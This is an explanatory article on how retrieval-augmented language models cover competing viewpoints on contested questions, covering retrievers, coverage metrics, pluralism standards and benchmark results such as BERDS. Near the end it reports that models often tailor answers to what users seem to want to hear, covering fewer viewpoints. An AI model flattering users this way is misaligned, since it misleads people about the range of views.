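# Whether retrieval-augmented language models cover every viewpoint on contested questions, and how many documents that takes

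## How a retrieval-augmented answer is made and where a viewpoint can be lost

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search fetches documents for a question and a language model writes an answer from them. The collection of documents is the corpus, and the program that ranks them against the question is the retriever. Chatbots with web search work this way, as do tools that answer questions about a company's own files. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They described the method as combining two memories: what the model absorbed in training, which is hard to inspect or revise, and an external index of text, which people can read and replace.

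Much of the early work dealt with questions that have one right answer, such as where the eighth Dalai Lama was born. One good passage is enough to answer a question like that. A contested question, such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good, has several answers that people seriously defend, and one good passage may give only one of them. Here, a viewpoint is a position that answers the question, and coverage is full when every viewpoint on a reference list for the question appears at least once. Whether a RAG system achieves full coverage, and how many documents it needs, depends on every step between the question and the finished text.

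### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document in the corpus into passages, the short pieces that the retriever handles as units. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, cut the English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each. OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval* gives a default of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with each passage repeating 400 tokens of its neighbour. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024), in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, warn that very short passages leave some questions unanswerable and that very long ones add noise to the answer. On contested questions, a 100-word passage seldom has room for more than one side's case, so the retriever usually has to find each side separately.

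The system may first rewrite the question, for instance to fill in what "this" refers to in a running conversation. The retriever then scores the passages, sorts them and keeps the top k. This number, called the retrieval depth, is tiny compared with the size of the corpus. Karpukhin and colleagues give a range of 20 to 100 passages out of 21 million. OpenAI's search returns 10 results by default and at most 50. OpenAI's file-search tool splits a complex question into several searches, runs them in parallel, and by default passes the model at most 20 pieces of text. Cost and the limit on how much text fits into a prompt are two reasons for keeping k low.

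Last, the model writes. In the original design of Lewis and colleagues, the model worked out how probable an answer was given each passage separately, and then added up those probabilities, weighting each by the retriever's score:

P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

The sum weighted each of the top k passages by its score, so a passage with a low score had little effect on the generated text. Systems now commonly put all k passages into the prompt with the question and let the model weigh them.

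### Families of retriever

The oldest family in common use matches words. Its standard formula is BM25, which Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, set out in full. For each word of the query, a passage earns

w × tf / (tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L))

and its score is the sum of these amounts. Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, w is a weight that is higher for words that are rare in the corpus, and L is the passage's length divided by the average length. The constants k₁ and b are settings that an engineer chooses (k₁ has nothing to do with the retrieval depth k). With k₁ at 1.5 and a passage of average length, one occurrence of a word earns 40% of its weight and six occurrences earn 80%. No amount of repetition earns the whole. A passage that shares no word with the query scores zero, however well it answers the question.

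Embedding search addresses that last difficulty. One neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and another does the same for the question. Training adjusts the networks so that a question and a passage that answers it have similar embeddings. A passage's score is the dot product of the two lists, which is found by multiplying them number by number and adding the results. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of someone asking about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* when the useful passage has the word "villain". Matching those phrases by their words is difficult, but their embeddings can be close together. Because a passage's embedding does not depend on the question, a computer can calculate all 21 million in advance. Many systems run both kinds of search. The AI developer Anthropic describes a method that merges the best passages from BM25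 and embedding search, removes duplicates and adds the top k to the prompt.

Rerankers are the remaining family. A reranker takes the query and a passage together as a single input, so it can relate every word of one to every word of the other, and outputs a relevance score. *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics* (2026) attributes the gain over separate embeddings to this finer interaction between the two texts. But the network has to run again for every pair of question and passage, which makes it impractical for millions of passages. A retriever that needs less computation therefore supplies a shortlist, perhaps a thousand candidates as in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (2019), and the reranker reorders it.

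In their standard forms, all of these methods score each passage independently of the others. Robertson and Zaragoza explicitly assume that a document's relevance can be judged without reference to other documents, though they concede that this is open to argument. *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* likewise computes a separate probability for each passage. Passages are therefore not penalized for repetition, and two that make the same argument in nearly the same words get nearly the same score and rank close together. In *Joint Passage Ranking for Diverse Multi-Answer Retrieval*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2021) argued that passages should be scored jointly when a question has several answers, and they built a reranker that takes into account the passages it has already picked when choosing the next one.

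### One question and five passages

The ChatGPT question comes from the opening of *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (Chen and Choi, 2024), which presents BERDS, a benchmark of contested questions. Suppose the question's reference list has two viewpoints, "more harm than good" and "more good than harm", and a retriever returns the following five passages, all invented.

| Rank | What the passage argues | Viewpoint |
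|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pupils who let ChatGPT write their essays lose more than anyone gains from it | More harm |
| 2 | Its confident errors about medicine outweigh its uses | More harm |
| 3 | The fraud it makes easy costs society more than the tool is worth | More harm |
| 4 | The jobs it destroys matter more than the hours it saves | More harm |
| 5 | Free tutoring for millions outweighs the cheating and the mistakes | More good |

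Three measures describe such a ranking. Precision@k is the share of the top k passages that support at least one listed viewpoint. MRecall@k is 1 for a question if the top k passages together contain every listed viewpoint and 0 otherwise, so its average over a set of questions is the share with full coverage. Min and colleagues proposed it for factual questions with several answers, and Chen and Choi adapted it to viewpoints. Cover@k, from *PerSphere* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2024), is the share of a question's listed viewpoints that the top k documents contain, averaged over questions, so it counts partial coverage.

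| Measure | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision@k | 3/3 = 1 | 5/5 = 1 |
| MRecall@k | 0 | 1 |
| Cover@k | 1/2 = 0.5 | 2/2 = 1 |

Every retrieved passage is relevant, so precision is perfect at both depths, but the top three passages all argue the same side. The fourth adds another reason for the same verdict, and only the fifth supports the opposing one. If the corpus had held forty well-matched passages on harm, the passage on tutoring might have ranked 41st, and a system with k = 20 would not have passed it to the model.

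Precision can also be low when coverage is complete. If the top five results contain one passage for each side and three pages on how to open an account, Precision@5 is 0.4 while MRecall@5 is 1. Precision, whether high or low, therefore doesn't show whether the results are balanced.

MRecall and Cover give different numbers for the same performance, so their scores cannot be compared directly. If a retriever finds exactly one of two viewpoints on every question, its Cover is 0.5 and its MRecall is 0. A high MRecall is also harder to achieve when questions have more viewpoints. If each viewpoint independently had an 80% chance of appearing in the top k, both of two viewpoints would appear 64% of the time, and all of four only 41%. Real chances are not independent, because each passage in the top k takes a place another could have filled, but a longer list of viewpoints still has more that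 can be missed.

When a question has more than k answers, Min and colleagues count finding k of them as success. This avoids penalizing a retriever for a list that k passages could hardly cover, but it also means the score can fall as k rises. For a question with seven listed answers, the score at k = 5 is 1 if the top five passages contain five of them. If the next five passages add only one new answer, the score at k = 10 is 0, because all seven are now required.

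The contents of the reference list matter as much as the formula. Luo and colleagues list several distinct reasons under each of two opposing claims and count the reasons. If the five arguments in the table above are counted as five viewpoints, Cover@3 becomes 3/5. MRecall@3 becomes 1 because of its allowance for long lists, even though all three passages argue harm. Researchers disagree about what a reference list should contain.

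Evaluators must also decide whether a passage supports a viewpoint. A program can check for a short factual answer by looking for matching words, but an opinion can be worded in many ways. Chen and Choi therefore used a language model as an automatic judge, and its mistakes affect the scores.

### Where a viewpoint drops out

The tutoring argument can fail to reach the reader for three reasons: the corpus has no passage containing it, the retriever ranks every such passage below the cut-off, or the model receives one but leaves the argument out of its answer.

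Barnett and colleagues divided the failures more finely after building systems for research, teaching and biomedicine. They use "missing content" for what the corpus lacks and "missed the top ranked documents" for what the retriever fails to return. In another failure they list, the system retrieves a document but drops it before it reaches the model. Since k is the number of documents the model receives, that failure counts as a retrieval loss here. Two of their other failures occur while the model writes the answer. It may fail to extract an answer from the documents it received, or extract only part of one.

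Their cases were mostly requests for information, and contested questions differ in two ways. A well-behaved system replies that it can't answer a factual question when the corpus has nothing on it. But if the corpus has only one side of a dispute, the system can still answer from those passages, which may not reveal that the other side is missing. Second, passages that cover both sides of a dispute contradict each other, and Barnett and colleagues found that models typically fail to extract an answer when the prompt contains a lot of noise or contradictory information.

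The losses multiply. Take 100 contested questions and some invented rates. For 80% of the questions the corpus contains every listed viewpoint. Where it does, the top k passages include them all half the time. Where they do, the model states them all in three answers out of four. That leaves 80 questions after the corpus, 40 after the retriever and 30 after the model, or

0.80 × 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.30

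Seven in ten answers are incomplete, even though each step succeeds at least half the time. A model that dropped nothing would raise the share of complete answers from 30% to only 40%, while a retriever that found everything in the corpus would raise it to 60%, if the other rates stayed the same.

The calculation works only if each rate is measured on the questions that passed the previous step. A model tested on hand-picked passages may do worse with those an actual search retrieves. The effects of the corpus and the retriever are also hard to separate. MRecall@k in this example is 0.40, the product of the first two rates, but a poor corpus with an excellent retriever could produce the same score. Chen and Choi note that their own scores reflect both what the corpus contains and how well the retriever finds it.

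A coverage figure for retrieved passages therefore does not measure coverage in the answers. In this example, 40 questions have full coverage in the passages, but only 30 have it in the answers. Answers can also cover more than the passages do, because the model can draw on what it learned in training. Lewis and colleagues noted that their system could produce a correct answer that none of the retrieved documents contained. If the model in the example supplied the missing side from memory on 15 of the 60 questions where the passages fell short, 45 answers would be complete, five more than the passages alone could support. Readers would have no retrieved source for checking these additions.

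Luo and colleagues partly close the gap with a second measure, which counts a viewpoint only if a supporting document is in the top k and a language model, given that document, can state the viewpoint in a sentence. However, the model is given the documents one at a time, which makes the task easier than writing a single answer from all of them.

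## What counts as the full range of viewpoints

How often a system leaves out a viewpoint depends on which viewpoints an evaluator expects and on whether they all count equally. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked Americans whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad gun rights, and found six distinct viewpoints. Suppose an answer represents only two of them, support for stricter gun laws (held by about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (about 5%). The answer scores 2/6, or 0.33, if all six viewpoints count equally, and about 0.66 if each is weighted by the share of participants who hold it.

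Four standards recur in arguments about what counts as the full range of viewpoints. The first requires an answer to mention every viewpoint on a list, and the second requires only the reasonable ones. The other two require the answer to divide its space among viewpoints, either by how many people hold each or by how well reliable sources support it. The table below shows how the standards differ, using an example from Wu and Bodhwani (2026) about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Their paper, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, gives three possible positions. The table adds a conspiracy theory as a fourth, and all its figures are made up. The last column gives the share of a chatbot's answer that goes to each position.

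| Position | Residents who hold it | Space in reliable sources | Space in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand them broadly | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Expand them, with exemptions | 15% | 40% | 40% |
| Keep things as they are | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Reopen them to cars, because they are a plot to confine people to their districts | 5% | 0% | 0% |

### Every viewpoint, or every reasonable one

Chen and Choi's MRecall and Luo and colleagues' Cover count a viewpoint as soon as it appears. This standard is the easiest to apply because nobody has to find out how many people hold a viewpoint or, once the list of viewpoints exists, decide whether it deserves a hearing. It arguably also helps readers, who can reject a poor argument after seeing it but can't consider one that is missing. The answer about car-free streets fails this standard when all four positions are on the list.

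Counting mentions rewards long answers, though, including answers padded with views that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage, the share of listed viewpoints that an answer contains, with a second measure, validity:

validity = listed viewpoints in the answer / all viewpoints in the answer

An answer that gave all four listed positions on car-free streets and six invented ones would have a coverage of 1 and a validity of 0.4. Both figures depend on who wrote the list and who vetted it. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* takes its list from a crowd's free-form responses, broken down into non-overlapping claims, so the people who joined those discussions determined what a model has to cover.

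Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, include only reasonable answers in the range. They call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The reasonable answers to a question make up its Overton window, a political science term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model that gives all of them is Overton-pluralistic. Sorensen and colleagues argue that a model that gives only one reasonable answer may have chosen it arbitrarily or with a bias, and that opinionated advice from a model affects what its users later think. Seeing several answers encourages people to deliberate.

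To find the window, they suggest surveying a population, grouping similar responses, and then polling people on which are reasonable, with a minimum level of support. The choice of minimum can decide whether the chatbot's answer passes. The answer omits the conspiracy theory about car-free streets, so it passes at a 10% minimum, which puts the theory outside the window, but fails at 4%, which puts it inside. If the answer included the theory, then at the 10% minimum it would cover the full list but violate Overton pluralism, which excludes unreasonable answers.

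Poole-Dayan and colleagues turned the idea into a benchmark, OvertonBench. They recruited 1,208 people, chosen to resemble the US population, and gave each of them three of 60 questions. Participants wrote down their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well answers from eight language models represented their perspective. The researchers grouped people who had voted alike. An answer covered a group's viewpoint if the group's members rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. The models covered 39% of viewpoints on average. Counting viewpoints covered by any of the eight answers raised the figure to only 69%.

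A mention is much easier to achieve than a rating of 4, so these figures are not comparable with Cover or MRecall. The stricter test isn't obviously better, because someone may feel poorly represented by an answer that states their view accurately among five others. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports this problem with the automated version of the benchmark, in which a judge model predicts how well a response would represent one particular user. Some of the models in that paper were trained to give a wide range of views rather than answer in the style of a single user. The paper therefore changes the judge's prompt and treats the result as an adjusted setting that doesn't replace the original benchmark.

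### In proportion to holders, or to sources

Under what Sorensen and colleagues call distributional pluralism, a model is as likely to give an answer as the people it is meant to represent. If 40% of residents want to keep the streets as they are, a model that answers the question a hundred times should say so about forty times. For a single long answer, the nearest equivalent is to give each view space in proportion to how many people hold it. This standard is attractive because leaving out what most people think counts as a larger error than leaving out a rare opinion, and because readers get an idea of how opinion is divided. The chatbot's answer fails the standard because it gives supporters of the status quo, who are 40% of residents, 20% of the space.

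The standard requires choosing a population, and Sorensen and colleagues ask whose opinions a general-purpose system like ChatGPT should match. A model can also match a whole population well while making large errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large, prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still predicts the overall 50–50 split perfectly. They also point out that a small error can remove a minority's view entirely. If people divide 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers and a model gives 70%, 30% and 0%, it misplaces only ten percentage points but omits the answer chosen by one person in ten.

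Models can also cover a wide range of viewpoints without representing them in proportion. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared long texts by models with texts by people. Some models covered nearly the full range of aspects that people raised, but gave the rarer ones disproportionately little space.

Under Wikipedia's rule of due weight, an article should represent the significant viewpoints found in reliable sources in proportion to their prominence in those sources, not their popularity with the public. The rule uses the reliability of sources as a proxy for how well a viewpoint is supported, which helps readers who lack the time or training to judge the evidence themselves.

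The answer about car-free streets meets the due-weight standard because it gives each view the same share as the reliable sources do. No rewrite could also make it proportional to residents' views, since 40% of the sources but only 15% of residents support exemptions. It's also debatable whether the sources should prevail here. Traffic researchers know more than most residents about how closing a street affects journey times, but they have no comparable expertise in whether quiet streets matter more than easy parking. Their preferences on that question may still fill much of the reliable literature.

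### Questions of fact and questions of opinion

Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, favor representing opinions proportionally and think that RAG in its usual form works against this. Their argument starts from the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which evidence can remove. For example, someone who doesn't know the US corporate tax rate can look it up. Aleatoric uncertainty reflects real variation. Small business owners disagree about tax policy, so someone who reads everything they have written about it will still find a spread of opinions.

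Agrawal and colleagues describe the difference by what happens as the corpus D grows without limit. Here θ is what the question is about, and P(θ | D) is the probability that a reader of the corpus should give to each possible value of θ.

Question of fact: P(θ | D) → certainty about the one true value

Question of opinion: P(θ | D) → the distribution of opinion in the population

A search for facts should therefore narrow the possible answers, and a search for opinions should preserve their spread. The usual goal of retrieval, as they formalize it, is to maximize

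H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, retrieved passages)

where H is entropy, a number that is higher when probability is spread more evenly over the possible answers. The difference is greatest when the passages leave only one answer plausible. By this criterion, five passages that all complain about tax policy are better than five that disagree about it. Agrawal and colleagues also surveyed 36 benchmarks for RAG and found one that addressed the synthesis of opinions. Two more, including BERDS, evaluate the retrieval of different perspectives, and the others assume that a question has a definite answer.

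The formula fits those benchmarks better than it fits actual retrievers. BM25 and embedding search score each passage separately, so neither directly optimizes for a single answer, but passages that nearly repeat one argument can still displace those from the other side.

Agrawal and colleagues instead propose minimizing the distance between the distribution of opinion in the population and the distribution in the retrieved passages. They add a term for the impression the finished answer leaves on a reader, and another for the demographic group whose opinions the passages represent worst. They measure the distance between distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, calculated as the amount of opinion moved multiplied by how far it moves.

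The car-free streets can serve as an example. Put the four positions in a line, one step apart, from fewest car-free streets to most: reopen, keep, expand with exemptions, expand broadly. The answer gives exemptions 25 percentage points more than residents do. To match the residents, 20 of those points have to move one step, to "keep", and five have to move two steps, to "reopen":

0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30

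Now suppose that the surplus 25 points had gone to broad expansion. The same amount of opinion would be in the wrong place, but it would have one step further to go:

0.20 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.55

Replacing a view with a neighboring one therefore counts as a smaller error than replacing it with a distant one. This makes sense if the positions form a line, but in many disputes they don't. Agrawal and colleagues scored opinions from −30 (strongly negative) to +30 (strongly positive). On that scale, a resident who is furious that the plan goes too far and one who is furious that it is too timid get the same score.

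A more serious problem is that nobody knows the distribution of opinion in the population, which is what the search results should be compared with. Agrawal and colleagues estimate it from the corpus, and they acknowledge that the estimate fails if the corpus is a biased sample. On a forum for online sellers, for example, 90% of the posts about a new fee might be complaints, while 60% of all sellers are content with it and have posted nothing. If nine in ten passages returned by a search were complaints, the results would have a Wasserstein distance of zero from the corpus but would badly misrepresent the sellers. A larger corpus would not help if the same kind of people wrote the additional posts, because the probabilities in the argument above would converge on the distribution of opinion among people who post.

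This leaves the narrower claim that retrieval should not distort the opinions in the corpus. That may be enough for a company that wants to know what its forum contains. Agrawal and colleagues tested O-RAG, the system they built to demonstrate the idea, only on seller forums and hotel reviews. But if someone asks a search engine a political question, an answer that matches the corpus would reflect the views of whoever publishes most.

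### False balance

An answer that gives equal room to climate scientists and to people who deny that humans are warming the planet gives the false impression that experts are evenly split. Sorensen and colleagues accept that Overton pluralism can produce this false balance if the window is badly defined. They suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they noted in 2024 that language models struggled to do this.

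Agrawal and colleagues respond to a related objection, that searching for diverse opinions amplifies fringe or harmful ones. They want views represented in proportion to their prevalence, which gives fringe views little space. They also argue that filtering views out prevents users from seeing what is missing. But they measure prevalence in the corpus, where falsehoods can be common. If most posts in a corpus claimed that a working vaccine was useless, a proportional answer would mostly repeat that claim. Sorensen and colleagues see the same weakness in distributional pluralism and suggest limiting it to reasonable answers.

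The general reply to the objection is that disagreeing over values is different from disputing settled findings. The question of whether carbon dioxide warms the planet has a correct answer, as Sorensen and colleagues define the term, so there is no range of reasonable answers to present. Informed people disagree about how much economic growth to give up for lower emissions because they want different things. OvertonBench follows this distinction, since Poole-Dayan and colleagues chose questions that depend on values and that factual recall cannot resolve.

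The reply works for questions that are clearly of one kind, but many contested questions are mixtures. Whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good depends partly on how much fraud it makes possible, which researchers can investigate, and partly on how to weigh fraud against free tutoring. An answer may need to give a verdict on the first and a range of views on the second. The definition of "reasonable" is also a problem because it requires only evidence or widespread agreement, so a claim that researchers have refuted but a third of the public believes would qualify. Sorensen and colleagues allow additional restrictions imposed from above, and someone would have to use one to exclude this claim. Due weight excludes it without a special exception, if the editors have judged their sources well.

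### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should approach questions objectively by default, though it can take a side when asked. It should not tell people what they seem to want to hear. 林 (2026) writes in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that users and developers have to request a particular viewpoint explicitly, and the model should not adopt one by guessing at their preferences.

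In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version of the Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, also by Mowshowitz, lists the rules of an earlier version, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum".

Making objectivity the default does not settle which of the four standards an answer should meet, because a model can describe two positions impartially and still leave out four others. Meta's stated aim for Llama 4, released in 2025, was more specific about the number of viewpoints. Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote Meta as saying that the model should be able to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue". Their question about gun control had six viewpoints, so an answer with two sides would fall well short of full coverage.

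Neutrality and coverage may even conflict. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with an earlier study of how politically slanted people found models' answers. On the 15 questions that the studies shared, models that represented more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. Only seven models appeared in both studies, so a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. Still, Poole-Dayan and colleagues plausibly suggest that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral because it omits minority views.

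OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, Constantin reports. Language models also often seem to guess at what the user wants to hear, which directly reduces the range of viewpoints they cover. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found in its experiments that models covered less of the range of the crowd's claims when they had information about the user's beliefs.

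## How many passages it takes to find every viewpoint

The number of passages a retriever must return to cover both sides of a dispute depends mainly on how rare the less common side is. In a simple model of this, a share p of the passages supports one side, a share q supports the other, and the rest support neither. The retriever draws passages independently at random. Real retrievers rank passages instead, but the model gives a baseline for interpreting their results.

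### Two sides and random draws

On average, it takes 1/(p + q) draws to find a passage that supports either side. With probability p/(p + q) that passage supports the first side, and the other side then takes a further 1/q draws. Otherwise it supports the second side, and the first takes a further 1/p draws. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities and simplifying gives

expected number of passages = 1/p + 1/q − 1/(p + q)

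A system with a fixed retrieval depth needs another figure, the chance that k passages contain both sides. The first side is absent from all k passages with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and the second with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. Subtracting both from 1 removes the case in which neither side appears twice, so the formula adds it back once:

chance of both within k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ − (1 − q)ᵏ + (1 − p − q)ᵏ

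The table below applies these formulas to two cases. In both, 55% of the passages take a side.

| | Sides with 27.5% and 27.5% | Sides with 50% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of passages until both appear | 5.5 | 20.2 |
| Chance of both within 5 | 62% | 21% |
| Chance of both within 10 | 92% | 40% |
| Chance of both within 20 | over 99% | 64% |
| Passages needed for a 95% chance | 12 | 59 |

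Precision would be 0.55 in either case. In the lopsided one, finding the rarer side takes 20 draws on average, nearly the whole total needed to find both. Halving that side's share to 2.5% would double the total to about 40, while raising the common side's share from 50% to 60% would leave it at about 20. Although the average is about 20, a set of 20 passages would miss a side more than a third of the time.

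The same pattern occurs outside contested topics. *Covering the Unseen* (2026) examines factual questions that need two different pieces of evidence. On two question sets, the top five passages nearly always contained one piece but contained the other only 41.2% and 37.9% of the time. They contained both for 38.6% and 35.0% of the questions, so finding both depended almost entirely on finding the harder piece.

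With more viewpoints, the number of passages rises faster than the number of viewpoints. The problem is the same for someone who buys boxes of cereal to collect every coupon, because the last few coupons take the longest to find. If m viewpoints have equal shares, and a share r of the passages supports one of them, the expected number is

(m / r) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

With r at 0.55, this gives 5.5 passages for two viewpoints and 27 for six, so three times as many viewpoints require almost five times as many passages. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on gun control.

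### Where BERDS gets its questions and viewpoints

BERDS, a benchmark by Chen and Choi, measures coverage with actual retrievers and large corpora. Its 3,208 questions come from three sources and have an average of 2.3 viewpoints each. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote most of the viewpoints. Chen and Choi used a quarter of the questions for tuning and calculated their scores on the rest.

| Source | Questions | Viewpoints per question | How the viewpoints came about |
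|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna, a set of debating arguments paired with counterarguments | 1,000 | 2.0 | GPT-4 wrote a yes/no question that each pair answers in opposite ways, then turned it into a statement and its negation |
| Kialo, a debate website | 1,032 | 2.9 | For yes/no questions, the site supplied one side and GPT-4 wrote the other |
| OpinionQA, survey questions from the US pollster Pew | 1,176 | 2.0 | GPT-4 turned the first and last answer options into a supporting and an opposing statement |

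About 9% of the Kialo questions ask for something other than yes or no, such as the best alternative to Twitter. Each answer listed on the site counts as a viewpoint, and these questions must have about 12 viewpoints each to bring the Kialo average to 2.9. But they make up only 3% of BERDS. Nearly all the other questions need only one passage for "yes" and one for "no" to cover every viewpoint.

The list of viewpoints in BERDS can merge positions that a survey keeps apart. Pew asked whether a gun in the household would make people feel safer, less safe, or neither. The viewpoints in BERDS are that a gun increases one's sense of safety and that it does not, so a passage by someone who feels no different counts for the same side as one by someone who feels less safe. A list with finer distinctions would have lowered the coverage figures below. The list seems sound by its own standard, since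 Chen and Choi inspected 60 questions and found minor errors in two.

The judge is Mistral-7B, a smaller language model that Chen and Choi trained on about 3,000 pairs of a passage and a viewpoint, labeled by GPT-4. It outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the passage supports the viewpoint, explicitly or implicitly. It should output "no" if the passage opposes the viewpoint or is merely on the same topic. Chen and Choi preferred the small model to GPT-4 because it is cheaper and other researchers can rerun it. The two models' answers matched 94% of the time.

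### Coverage at 5, 10 and 100 passages

Most of the figures for different numbers of retrieved passages (k) come from Contriever, an embedding retriever, searching Sphere, a web snapshot split into 906 million passages. The highest scores at k = 5 and k = 10 come from NV-Embed-v2, a much larger embedding model, searching the same corpus.

| Share of questions with full coverage | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
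|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever on Sphere | 30.6% | 45.7% | 83.1% |
| NV-Embed-v2 on Sphere | 39.5% | 55.5% | not reported |

With five passages, even the best retriever missed at least one side on six in ten questions. Retrieving ten passages instead of five increased the share of questions on which Contriever found every side by 15 percentage points. Switching from Contriever to NV-Embed-v2 at five passages would have added only 9. Going from ten passages to 100 added another 37 points for Contriever. Survey questions were the hardest. With ten passages, Contriever found every side on 38.7% of them, compared with 43.3% of Kialo questions and 55.1% of ArguAna questions.

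Chen and Choi also counted how many passages each retriever had to return before every viewpoint appeared. They stopped at 100 passages and averaged only over the questions for which the retriever had found every viewpoint by then. The last column of the next table, which is not in their paper, gives the average over all questions, counting each failure as 101 passages, the fewest it could have needed. DPR is the embedding retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues, and the Google corpus consists of passages from the first 100 search results for each question.

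| Corpus | Retriever | Average number of passages, successes only | Questions with full coverage by k = 100 | Lower bound on the average for all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | BM25 | 29.8 | 41.5% | 71 |
| Wikipedia | DPR | 30.9 | 36.7% | 75 |
| Wikipedia | Contriever | 24.7 | 55.6% | 59 |
| Sphere | BM25 | 20.8 | 77.3% | 39 |
| Sphere | DPR | 37.4 | 48.9% | 70 |
| Sphere | Contriever | 17.8 | 83.1% | 32 |
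| Google results | BM25 | 21.0 | 72.1% | 43 |
| Google results | Contriever | 18.2 | 76.2% | 38 |

The figure of 17.8 is easy to misread as the number of documents that a system should retrieve. First, the unit is a passage of 100 words, so 17.8 of them come to about 1,800 words, not 18 web pages. Second, the average leaves out the 17% of questions on which Contriever failed. Including them raises it to at least

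0.831 × 17.8 + 0.169 × 101 ≈ 32

and the true figure is higher if any of those questions needed more than 101 passages, or if no number would have been enough.

Leaving out failures also makes the averages unsafe to compare with each other. DPR's average is higher on Sphere (37.4 passages) than on Wikipedia (30.9), but DPR succeeded on more questions on Sphere, and its average there includes hard questions that would have counted as failures on Wikipedia. The lower bounds are in the opposite order, at 70 for Sphere and 75 for Wikipedia.

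The average of 17.8 passages is also not typical. Contriever found every viewpoint within ten passages on 45.7% of questions, which is more than half of its successes. For the overall average to be 17.8, the remaining successes must have taken about 31 to 36 passages on average. The questions therefore divide roughly into those that ten passages or fewer can cover, those that need several dozen, and one in six that 100 passages don't cover.

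Retrieving even more passages brings smaller gains. Chen and Choi pooled the top 100 passages from each of several retrievers, up to 300 per question, and found that passages from Sphere covered every viewpoint for 89.2% of questions.

### Why rankings fall short of random draws

Contriever's precision on Sphere was 55.3% at k = 5 and 52.8% at k = 10. If the relevant passages were split equally between the two sides and drawn at random, they would cover both sides on 62% of questions at k = 5 and 91% at k = 10. The actual figures were 31% and 46%. Chen and Choi do not make this comparison, and the estimates in this part are simple arithmetic on their results.

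One possible reason is that the rarer side has a much smaller share. With 47.6% of passages for one side and 7.7% for the other, the model matches the result at k = 5 but predicts too much at greater depths.

| | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws, equal sides | 62% | 91% | almost 100% |
| Random draws, 47.6% and 7.7% | 31% | 55% | almost 100% |
| Contriever on Sphere | 31% | 46% | 83% |

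No single pair of shares fits all three results, because a side with even a 5% share would almost certainly appear within 100 random draws. The shares must differ between questions or decline further down the ranking. Suppose that two sides each have 27.5% of the passages on 40% of questions, that the rarer side has only 2% on another 50%, and that one side never appears on the last 10%. The model then predicts 29%, 46% and 83%, with an average of about 21 passages for the successes, close to the observed 17.8. Other mixtures would fit about as well, so these shares are not an estimate of the real ones, but they show that an ordinary imbalance between sides could account for the shortfall.

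Questions also differ in how many relevant passages they have. An average precision of 55% could mean that slightly over half of the passages for each question are relevant, or that some questions have only relevant passages and the rest have none. In the second, extreme case, with both sides equally represented, full coverage would be 52% at k = 5 and 53% at k = 10. Uneven relevance could therefore explain much of the gap at ten passages, but not the low figure at five. Longer lists of viewpoints explain little, since only 3% of the questions have them.

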